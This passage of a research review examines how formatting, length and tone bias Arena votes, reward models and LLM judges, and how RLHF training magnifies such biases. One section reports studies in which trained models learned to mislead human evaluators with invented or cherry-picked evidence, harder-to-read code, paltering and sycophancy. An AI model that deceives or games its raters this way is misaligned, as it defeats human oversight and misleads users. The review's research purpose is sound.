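Surge AI says it did something similar with 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells annotation by people it presents as more careful than volunteers, so it benefits if developers distrust public votes. In one of the two votes it gives as examples, the voter preferred an answer saying that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much at the same depth. Surge AI says the answer won because it looked more confident, but votes don't include the voters' reasons.

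The 52% figure is hard to interpret because Surge AI doesn't say how it chose the votes, whether its staff knew how people had voted, or how it treated ties. The staff would have disagreed with about half the votes if people had picked between two answers at random. Taken at face value, the audit implies that votes are unrelated to quality, but Caoui found that Arena voters tend to prefer chatbots with higher test scores. A sample of unusually close contests could explain the difference. The cake pan example shows that a voter can reward a plain error, but the audit can't show how often this happens or whether polish was the cause.

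### Votes on web pages and games

People also vote on things that chatbots build. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists separate rankings for generated web pages and full web applications. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two browser games made from the same brief and vote for the better one. Visual design is part of the product here, so preferring the better-looking game may be a fair judgment.

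Voters in *3D GameDev Arena* play the games before judging them, but the rating formula gives each game-making system a single strength and has no term for appearance. A system can therefore climb by making games that look better or play better, and its rating doesn't distinguish between the two. Counting headings and bold passages would help little with a game. Researchers could instead ask people to rate looks and controls separately, or give the same working game two different designs, as Tractinsky and colleagues did with cash machines.

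### Voters differ

In Caoui's model, people's tastes follow a bell curve. The taste for length has a mean of 0.694 and a standard deviation of 1.098, which implies that about a quarter of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. For bold text, the mean is 0.103 and the standard deviation is 0.680, so about 44% prefer less of it. People are almost evenly split on emojis.

These shares depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. In Arena's 2025 data, a person's votes can be linked only within a session, and sessions average 1.2 votes, so the data provide little direct evidence of anyone's lasting taste.

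Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, chose 115 Arena users who had each voted at least 25 times and ranked the chatbots separately for each person. The personal Bradley–Terry rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. With Elo ratings, which change a little after every vote, the average correlation was 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking fails most users.

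That conclusion goes too far. These people wrote 59 different questions on average and the ranking covers 20 chatbots, so a typical person saw each chatbot only about six times. Personal rankings based on so few votes would differ widely even if everyone had the same taste. The same votes also produced both 0.04 and 0.43, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the method.

Prolific's evidence of individual differences is better, because it looked for patterns that people repeat. Some people, for example, often choose an overall winner they have rated worse on one of the four qualities. A person who showed one such pattern was 2.7 times as likely to show it again as expected by chance. But knowing someone's earlier judgements hardly helped Prolific predict which chatbot that person would prefer. So people may differ more in how they weigh an answer's qualities than in which answer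 they choose.

The effect of bold text may also depend on the topic. In the French votes, bold text raised the odds of winning by 64% for questions about politics and by 15% for questions about education, though the estimates for smaller topics are imprecise. For translations, where emphasis has little use, the estimate was negative but not clearly different from zero. This pattern could mean that voters value bold text where it helps them find information, or that they rely on appearance when they find the content hard to judge.

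### Why the votes cannot settle over-crediting

If someone voted for the false but tidy account of the Moon's phases, these data would show a win for an answer with one more heading and a few more list items. They wouldn't show that the answer was wrong or whether the voter believed it. Many votes don't favor either answer. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among voters, 17.0% of votes were for "both are bad" and another 18.7% were ties. If standards are rising, coefficients from 2024 may no longer describe how people vote.

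Longer answers may win because they are better. LMSYS gives the example of a chatbot that explains its reasoning step by step, which can make its answers both longer and more accurate. The regression would attribute some of the resulting wins to length, so the adjusted ranking would penalise the chatbot for a practice that improves its accuracy. A repetitive answer of the same length that won by looking thorough would affect the length coefficient in the same way.

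Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether adjusting the French ranking for style brings it closer to chatbots' scores on tests of ability, as it should if style merely distorted the votes. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with a broad index of test results. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and adjusting for length and wording as well lowered it to 0.635. Adjusting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of six more specialised tests.

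The comparisons cover between 10 and 38 models, so all the formatting differences could be due to chance. The tests also measure skills such as advanced mathematics and programming, which have little to do with whether an everyday answer is accurate. Still, there is no sign that removing the effect of style makes the ranking more accurate, and the results are consistent with it removing some real quality too.

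An adjustment can also miss distortion, because it removes only the effects of features that someone has thought to count. An invented quotation in a short, plain paragraph therefore keeps all the credit it wins. Prolific's results for flattery suggest that some of the credit people give for manner is unrelated to headings or length.

The voting sites could settle much of this by randomly varying the formatting of otherwise identical answers, as Zilinskas and colleagues recommend. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials. About 4,900 votes, a tiny fraction of what Arena has collected, would be enough to reliably detect that people choose the formatted version 52% of the time. The trial would measure only preference unless the site also asked voters about correctness.

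## Tests of reward models on answers that differ only in style

Style bias is easier to test in reward models than in people, because a model can score thousands of answers, while people get tired and may guess the purpose of the test. Researchers have the model score both answers in a content-matched pair, such as the same answer with and without bold type. If bold type doesn't affect the scores, the bold version should score higher in about half the pairs.

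Zhang and colleagues ran this test on seven systems. They collected answers from seven small chatbots and, for each feature, made 200 pairs by removing the feature from answers that contained it. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

| System | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, as LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
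| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% |

With 200 pairs, a system with no preference would usually choose the styled answer 43% to 57% of the time. Every system here except Zephyr-Beta clearly favored bold type, while lists made no detectable difference to ArmoRM or Zephyr-Beta. FsfairX strongly favored answers without emojis. These systems date from 2024 or earlier, and apart from a fairly general preference for bold type, their preferences differed.

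The result for bold is also the easiest to attribute to style alone, because removing bold type doesn't change the wording. Removing a link takes away a possible source, and removing list marks can leave fragments that are harder to read.

A text reward model receives bold type as asterisks rather than the formatted text a reader sees, so a better mood or a pleasing first glance can't explain why it would score bolded answers higher. It must have learned, from labels or from earlier training, that answers with those asterisks tend to be preferred.

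### How a small bonus wins almost every pair

A win rate of 98% sounds like an overwhelming preference, but it measures how consistently a model favours a feature and not how strongly. Suppose that raters choose the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer 57% of the time, as the two annotators in *Judging the Judges* did. A Bradley–Terry reward model that has learned this exactly will give the formatted version a slightly higher score:

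rA − rB = ln(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.28

If the bonus is the same for every answer, the formatted version gets the higher score in every pair and its win rate is 100%. The reward model has copied the raters' mild preference perfectly, yet a comparison of 57% with 100% makes it look far more biased than they are. (If some raters' choices depend on the answer, with formatting helping some answers and harming others, an accurate model would sometimes favour the plain version.)

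The test can therefore detect a preference for a style without showing whether it is strong enough to outweigh a factual error. To find that out, a researcher has to compare a polished answer that contains an error with a plainer one that is correct.

### Setting style against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt had a right answer and a wrong one, and each answer came in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. This design comes close to varying correctness and style independently, which the formatting experiments with human raters did not do.

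In the benchmark's "easy" comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style. In the "normal" ones, both answers have the same style, and in the "hard" ones, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a reward model that scores content should do well on all three, while one that relies on length or markdown will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the right answer was chosen.

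| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Of the nearly 40 reward models tested, the Skywork model had the highest overall average, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. On these hard comparisons in mathematics, it chose the right answer only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR, by contrast, did worst when the right answer was more elaborate.

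The drop from easy to hard comparisons is good evidence that style can outweigh correctness, but much of the drop probably comes from length and detail rather than formatting. In the chat pairs, short answers averaged 40 tokens and detailed plain ones at least 350. Two of the three hard comparisons pair a short right answer with a much longer wrong one. The third compares plain text with markdown, and there too the wrong chat answers were longer, by about 40% on average.

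One of the benchmark's examples suggests that reward models may also barely penalize factual errors. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. When the sentence wrongly said "entanglement" instead, the score was 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

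The extra clause raised the score by only 0.19, and the error lowered it by just 0.01, so the longer wrong answer scored higher than the right one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap this small means the wrong answer should win only about 54% of the time. A reward model that detected the error could have had the same bias toward length and still ranked the answers correctly. Poor results on hard comparisons can therefore come from weak knowledge as well as from a strong style bias, and when an error is subtler, a smaller style bias is enough to outweigh the penalty for it.

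### Newer reward models

Leading developers don't publish the reward models behind their chatbots, so outsiders can test only open ones. Some newer open models are less sensitive to formatting than their predecessors, but it still affects all the models below.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that covers 12 sources of bias. One, which they call "beauty bias", is a preference for attractive formatting even when the content is wrong. They started from pairs of answers in which people had preferred one. A language model then stripped formatting from the preferred answer and added formatting to the other, changing as little else as possible. A second language model removed pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better, leaving 304 pairs for this bias.

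The table shows how many of each system's originally correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting, with the corresponding figures for length.

| System | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4% | 15.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 35.2% | 38.2% |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | 50.2% | 21.4% |
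| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as LLM judge | 22.1% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, as LLM judge | 17.6% | 22.5% |
| o4-mini, as LLM judge | 13.7% | 30.5% |

The figure for formatting fell by more than half between Skywork's 2024 model and its 2025 successor built on the same Llama model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to larger and better-curated training data. Formatting now misleads the newer Skywork models more often than length does, perhaps because developers have known about length bias for longer and worked harder to remove it.

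These percentages probably overstate the effect of formatting, because any rewriting will change some verdicts. Across the nine biases that apply to reward models, rewriting turned 288 of the newer Llama-based Skywork model's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but it also turned 243 wrong verdicts into correct ones. The net loss was 45 verdicts out of 3,004, which could just about be chance. The researchers don't report how many wrong verdicts became correct when only the formatting changed, so the true effect for this model may be well below 20%. For most of the other systems, clearly more verdicts became wrong than became correct.

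In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on RM-Bench's hard comparisons before trying to correct the models. A small Skywork model from 2025 chose the right answer 60.0% of the time, against an average of 52.5% for all five. That is progress, although the older InternLM2-7B scored 58.3%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the original RM-Bench paper, where InternLM2-7B scored 45.1%. The two groups evidently selected or averaged the comparisons differently.

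The same researchers built a second test from Arena votes, using pairs in which the voter chose the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the other. The five reward models agreed with the voter in between 20.3% (RM-Mistral-7B) and 50.7% (InternLM2-7B) of these pairs. A score below 50% is not good evidence of bias, because the researchers selected the pairs by how people voted. Suppose 60% of voters prefer the longer of two answers. Only the other 40% of votes can enter the test, and a reward model that correctly predicts the majority will get every one of them wrong. The test is more useful for comparing reward models with each other.

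### When the correction goes too far

Removing one bias from a reward model can introduce the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. One of the five led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, at the time. For each problem they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words).

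An older model chose the correct answer far more often when it was wordy. Several newer models were more likely to reject a correct answer when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage favoring long answers, and the researchers think this went too far. A correct but wordy solution to a simple sum may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it shouldn't score below a wrong answer.

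Length seems to affect scores less among ordinary answers than in pairs designed to reveal length bias. Fein and colleagues used the five reward models to score 64 candidate answers to each of several hundred everyday prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the models.

All five models also gave hedged answers lower scores. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. People in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues similarly noticed fewer errors in assertive answers, so in this case the reward models' bias matches a demonstrated human error, though both concern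 tone rather than polish.

A high RewardBench 2 score gives little assurance that a reward model is free of these biases. The leading model was among those that had them. When the researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity that tracked length, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%, so the score depends little on whether a model has that bias. In JudgeBiasBench, too, models with similar accuracy differed in bias. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and the newer Llama-based Skywork model were both about 83% accurate before any rewriting, but formatting overturned 35.2% of the first model's correct verdicts and 20.4% of the second's.

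### LLM judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik gave five LLM judges the same 30 pairs that the two human annotators saw. The judges could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the markdown version 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83% and Llama 3.3 70B 73%. GPT-4o chose the markdown version 53% of the time and the prose version 40%, close to the human figure.

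The gap between machine and human choices may overstate the judges' bias. The judges ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer every time, so a weak preference could produce a lopsided result, as it can in a reward model. JudgeBiasBench's results fit this reading. In that test, where one answer was better, formatting overturned about 12% to 22% of correct verdicts by the stronger general-purpose judges. Formatting may often act as a tie-breaker, deciding most cases where the content is the same and fewer where it differs. But the two studies mostly used different models, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile their results.

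The judges' preference for markdown also depended on the topic. In the full set of 50 pairs, which each judge saw in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for questions on mathematics and reasoning. For creative writing, Claude showed no overall preference and GPT-4o favoured prose. Soumik suggests that the judges may be responding to a real advantage, since headings and code blocks help more in a technical answer than in a story. If so, bias does not explain the whole gap. Asking people to judge many more technical pairs would show whether they also prefer markdown in technical answers.

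Telling the judges to reason step by step before choosing reduced their preference for markdown a little. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose fell from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If haste alone explained this preference, one might expect a bigger drop.

These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Their variety is a reason not to assume a change in either direction, since two judges of the same generation, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, were at opposite ends of the range.

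### What reward models inherit from people

The best evidence on whether reward models inherit raters' biases comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues, because they showed the same pairs of answers to people and to reward models. To make each pair, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, such as list structure, and then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, so any awkward phrasing this introduced shouldn't favour either one. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

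Reward models' preference for lists looks much like people's. Reward models chose the version with a list in roughly nine pairs out of ten, and the majority of human raters did so about as often. This is a large exception to the overall average across features, where people slightly disliked the features and a reward model liked them.

Taking a majority exaggerates individual preferences. If each person independently chose the list 80% of the time, a majority of three would choose it in about 90% of pairs. But 80% is still far above the 57% in *Judging the Judges*, and it comes from many more people. The results may differ because Bharadwaj and colleagues used single-sentence questions, such as one about the health benefits of exercise, which often suit a list. They also told participants to pay close attention to "the content and formatting", which may have led them to give formatting more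 weight than usual. Even so, their result weakens the claim that people are nearly indifferent to lists.

The reward models and the human majorities disagreed on about 15% of these pairs, which is close to the 18% expected by chance if both chose lists 90% of the time regardless of the question. The models seem to have learned a general preference for lists, with little sign that they can tell when a list is helpful.

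These people said only which answer they preferred, so their choices don't show that they over-credited the lists.

### What AI labellers contribute

Many of the labels used to train open reward models come from language models. All four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were trained on the Skywork collection, which the researchers describe as recording human choices. But *Skywork-Reward* (2024) identifies four of its datasets as entirely synthetic and notes the growing reliance on automated labelling. So some of the labels favouring lists in that collection probably came from language models rather than people.

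Zhang and colleagues compared human and AI labels by measuring how often each feature appeared in winning and losing answers. They conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, and that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger. Winning answers were on average 20% longer than losing ones in human votes from Chatbot Arena, and 36% longer in AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 is the judge. People had the stronger preference for exclamation marks, which were 17% more common in winning answers than in losing ones when people judged and 7% more common when GPT-4 did.

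The human and GPT-4 results are not directly comparable because people and GPT-4 judged answers to different questions from different chatbots. AlpacaEval also compares 258 models of widely varying quality with a single reference model, so if the better models write more, winning answers will be longer even if length itself has no effect on GPT-4's judgments.

The instructions given to GPT-4 seem to matter too. In UltraFeedback, another dataset with GPT-4 labels, winning answers were 13% longer than losing ones, a smaller difference than in the human votes. GPT-4 had scored each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and the dataset's makers averaged the scores. Zhang and colleagues think this reduced the influence of format on its scores. Similarly, people who had looked for errors gave overall scores that better matched those errors.

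Reward models trained on AI labels are not clearly worse than those trained on human labels at choosing correct answers over well-presented wrong ones, though they should be if AI labels were the main source of style bias. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared reward models trained on equal-sized samples from four datasets. The one trained on Anthropic's crowdworker labels had the best average score on RM-Bench (60.1%), but the one trained on human votes from Chatbot Arena had the worst (52.2%). A model trained on Nectar, whose rankings come from GPT-4, scored 54.1%.

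*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar comparison. Training on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from AI, gave an RM-Bench score of 71.8%, against 66.3% for HelpSteer2, whose ratings come from people. These scores average the easy, normal and hard comparisons, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. Even so, the results make it unlikely that human labels are generally better than AI labels.

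A reward model's scores may also depend on which language model an answer sounds like. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues measured how typical an answer was of that model's writing, compared with the others'. All five reward models gave slightly higher or lower scores to answers that resembled certain models' writing. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, with some between 0.2 and 0.4. One possible cause is that those language models had written many of the answers in the reward models' training data, so the reward models learned to treat familiar phrasing as a sign of quality.

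### What the reward model adds

A preference for jargon is the clearest candidate for an error that arises in the reward model itself. In the Skywork data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. This slight advantage may have been deserved, because people who know a subject use its vocabulary. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models and people pairs of answers in which the jargon added nothing, for example by changing "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Reward models often favoured the version with more jargon, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. They also disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness.

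The reward model seems to have learned a shortcut. In the training data, technical words appeared with useful content often enough to help predict which answer raters preferred, so the model learned to reward the words themselves. The raters need not have made any mistake, because this could have happened even if they had always chosen the more expert answer for its substance.

Reward models are most prone to shortcuts when a feature is easy to detect and real quality is not, and formatting is among the easiest features to detect. *SteerRM* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into recognisable parts, to look for signals of formatting inside reward models. One signal responded to the double asterisks that mark bold type, whether the text was about a kitchen or a member of a marketing team. Such signals appeared in the early layers, which process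 the text first. Similar signals turned up across models, but the models differed in how much they relied on them.

That fits the idea that a reward model's ability to detect formatting comes from the underlying language model, while training on preference labels determines how much formatting affects the score. A small reward model may lack the knowledge needed to recognise that the Earth's shadow doesn't cause the phases of the Moon. If it can't distinguish the correct explanation from the wrong one, a heading and a list may be the best clue available.

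None of these researchers has separated all three sources of bias in one experiment. To do so, they would need to have people and a language model label the same answer pairs, then train two reward models from the same starting point, one on each set of labels. They could then test both models on content-matched pairs that people had also judged. A bias shared by people and the model trained on their labels would be consistent with the model having learned it from them. Any extra bias in the other model would come from the AI labels, and any bias that the human-trained model had but people lacked would come from the reward model itself.

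### Pictures

Image reward models, which score how well a generated picture answers a prompt, are closer to the original aesthetic–usability effect because they judge something visual. They tend to give deliberately unattractive pictures lower scores even when the prompt asks for them. If someone asks for a blurry, badly lit snapshot, a beautiful photograph is the wrong answer, so scoring it higher is a clearer mistake than preferring a tidy list.

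The cause of the mistake is again uncertain. Raters may choose the more attractive picture without checking it against the prompt. Or the training data may contain so few requests for ugly pictures that the more attractive picture almost always wins, and the reward model never has to learn the exception. It could then make the error even if every rater had judged correctly.

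## Training experiments that add, magnify or reduce style bias

In training experiments, researchers control the labels, so they can add a known bias, measure its effect on the reward model and then on the chatbot, and try to remove it. This lets them show where a bias came from and what it does to a chatbot, which tests of finished reward models can't do.

### How few labels it takes

Zhang and colleagues took about 72,000 answer pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and deleted every pair containing the kind of formatting they wanted to study. They then added a small number of content-matched pairs in which the formatted answer always won, and trained a reward model on the resulting data. The table shows how often that model preferred the formatted version.

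| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs, but the conditions made the bias easy to learn. The added pairs were the only evidence about formatting in the data, and they all favored the formatted answer. An ordinary dataset would contain thousands of pairs in which the formatted answer lost. The researchers also made the test pairs in the same way as the added ones. And a high win rate need not mean a strong preference. The experiment suggests that a rare bias can still matter if nothing else in the data contradicts it. It does not show that careless raters could spoil an ordinary dataset by mislabeling 0.7% of the pairs.

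### From the reward model to the chatbot

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. A chatbot writes several answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. When Zhang and colleagues used a reward model with both planted biases, the share of selected answers containing bold type rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share containing lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model that had no added pairs.

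They then trained a chatbot in two ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Here each pair was the best and worst of five answers, as scored by the reward model. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot in small steps towards higher scores. The table shows the share of answers with each kind of formatting, and results on AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests, judged by a language model) and two mathematics tests.

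| Chatbot | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval 2 | School maths | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 30.0% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 30.6% |

The one-round and three-round versions of DPO used the same number of prompts, but in the later rounds the chatbot wrote new answers. These already contained more formatting, and the reward model could favour the most formatted of them, so a bias can grow from one round to the next.

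It is less clear how much of the increase came from the planted pairs. The researchers also report figures for two chatbots that other teams trained from the same starting point, using reward models without planted pairs. One used bold type in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, and the other used bold type in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Ordinary preference training can evidently produce about as much formatting as training with planted pairs.

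Formatting changed far more than mathematical ability did. The AlpacaEval score tripled, possibly because the answers improved in ways the mathematics tests don't measure. Some of the rise may also be credit for formatting, since the judge is a language model and GPT-4 judges have strongly favored bold type.

### The price of a style bonus

How much harm this does depends on what the formatting displaces. Suppose that a reward model scores answers as follows:

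reward = quality + 0.3 × style

Quality and style vary independently across answers, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The weight of 0.3 is close to the 0.28 bonus that a reward model would learn from raters who choose the formatted version of an answer 57% of the time. The chatbot writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

On average, the highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the rewards is √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04, so the selected answer improves by these amounts:

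rise in quality = 1.77 × 1/1.04 ≈ 1.69

rise in style = 1.77 × 0.3/1.04 ≈ 0.51

Without the style bonus, quality would have risen by 1.77. The bonus makes the answers half a standard deviation more stylish but reduces the gain in quality by only about 4%.

Now suppose that the reward model is as biased as before, but quality varies only a fifth as much as style, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The rewards then have a standard deviation of √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. Selection raises style by 1.47 and quality by 0.20, which is about 45% less than the 0.35 that quality could have gained.

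Harm therefore depends on both the size of the bias and how hard quality is to improve. If all 16 answers wrongly attribute the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow, the reward model can only pick the tidiest wrong answer. The same percentages apply to training with a penalty for drift, if developers allow the same amount of drift with and without the bonus. The ideal policy then multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), which shifts quality and style in the same ratio as selection does.

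Quality still rises in both versions of the example. A style bonus unrelated to quality slows improvement but doesn't make answers worse. Quality would fall in the second version only if its correlation with style were below about −0.67, which might happen if the tidiest lists left out most of the explanation. If readers really value style at 0.3, the reward is correct and nothing is lost.

### Training for polish on purpose

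Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Aesthetics in Large Language Models*, treated good presentation as a goal. They had GPT-4o polish the preferred answers in UltraFeedback by improving their structure and layout while keeping the meaning. Each of some 50,000 prompts then had three answers: the polished one, the original preferred one and the original rejected one. Their method, TAPO, trains a chatbot to rank the three in that order, with adjustable weights for polish and for ordinary preference.

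They also tried DPO on the polished and original versions of the preferred answer, which is close to rewarding style alone. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4o as the judge throughout. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests.

| Training | Presentation | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4% | 41.3% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary preferences only | 30.9% | 44.2% | 34.7% |
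| Polish only | 46.9% | 38.9% | 26.0% |
| TAPO | 50.9% | 49.8% | 33.9% |

Training on polish alone improved the answers' presentation but made them worse by GPT-4o's other verdicts, so GPT-4o evidently didn't reward answers just for looking better. Polish alone also cut the score of an earlier version of the Llama model, which had not had preference training, from 64.1% to 50.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The model in the table lost only half a point on that test, so training on polish alone doesn't always cause such a large drop.

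TAPO avoided most of these drawbacks. The model trained with TAPO scored 3.2 points below the untrained model on Arena-Hard, but ordinary preference training on unpolished answers lowered the score by 2.4 points, so little of the drop is due to polish. With Qwen and Mistral models, TAPO raised the Arena-Hard score by five or six points. Polished answers were about as long as the originals on average, so length doesn't explain the results. But GPT-4o both polished the training answers and judged the outcome, which may have favoured TAPO. Three human annotators confirmed that the trained models' answers looked better, but they were not asked whether the answers were correct.

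### Longer answers

The best-known evidence that training magnifies a bias is about length and comes from models far weaker than today's. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack) and machine-made labels for conversations (RLCD). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

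To find out how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. The increase among these answers was only 2% of the overall increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the trained model wrote few answers as short as the original model's. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, it was 15%.

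Raters favoured length only slightly in the WebGPT labels, where the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. The reward model favoured it much more heavily. Its scores for answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and the trained chatbot's answers were more than twice as long as before. The reward model predicted only 61.5% of the labels correctly, so it had apparently learned little about what else raters wanted. This is the clearest example of a slight tendency in human labels growing at each later stage. It doesn't show that raters made a mistake, since the longer answers may have deserved to win.

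Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Language models standing in for human raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD. Training with the real reward models produced win rates of 58% and 63%. The simulated raters did not seem to be favoring length alone. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers were even longer but won only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length seems to have made the answers more detailed as well as longer.

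### More assertive and more convincing answers

Hosking and colleagues looked for a similar effect on tone. Across the answers in their experiment, ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The researchers call this finding preliminary, and it is weak evidence because the two models also differ in size, data and developer. Llama 2 was not always assertive, and when asked how to make sloe gin, it warned by default that doing so at home might be illegal.

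In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. One of the reward models for the question task was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

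Training with that reward model raised people's approval of the answers by 9.4 percentage points but barely made the answers more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. Training with a second reward model, itself trained on judgements of similar arguments, raised this rate from 41.0% to 65.1%. People misjudged 58.5% of the answers from the model trained with this second reward model, which is worse than chance.

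This comes close to the strong claim that a reward model can learn people's errors and magnify them, but polish doesn't seem to have been the cause. The trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. Its programs became less readable, which made their faults harder to find, so looking worse can make an answer more convincing.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). Of these, empty rhetoric is perhaps the closest to polish. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examines how selection and training amplify a tendency to agree with the user. It acknowledges that the reward models may have scored agreeable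 answers higher partly because of their encouraging style.

A more recent experiment found no general drift towards overconfidence. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one of the newer Skywork reward models. Training without a length correction changed neither the model's stated confidence nor its accuracy on trivia questions. The experiment covered only one small model and measured stated confidence rather than assertive tone. Still, it suggests that the effects reported in 2023 and 2024 depend on the reward model and the task, and aren't an inevitable result of RLHF.

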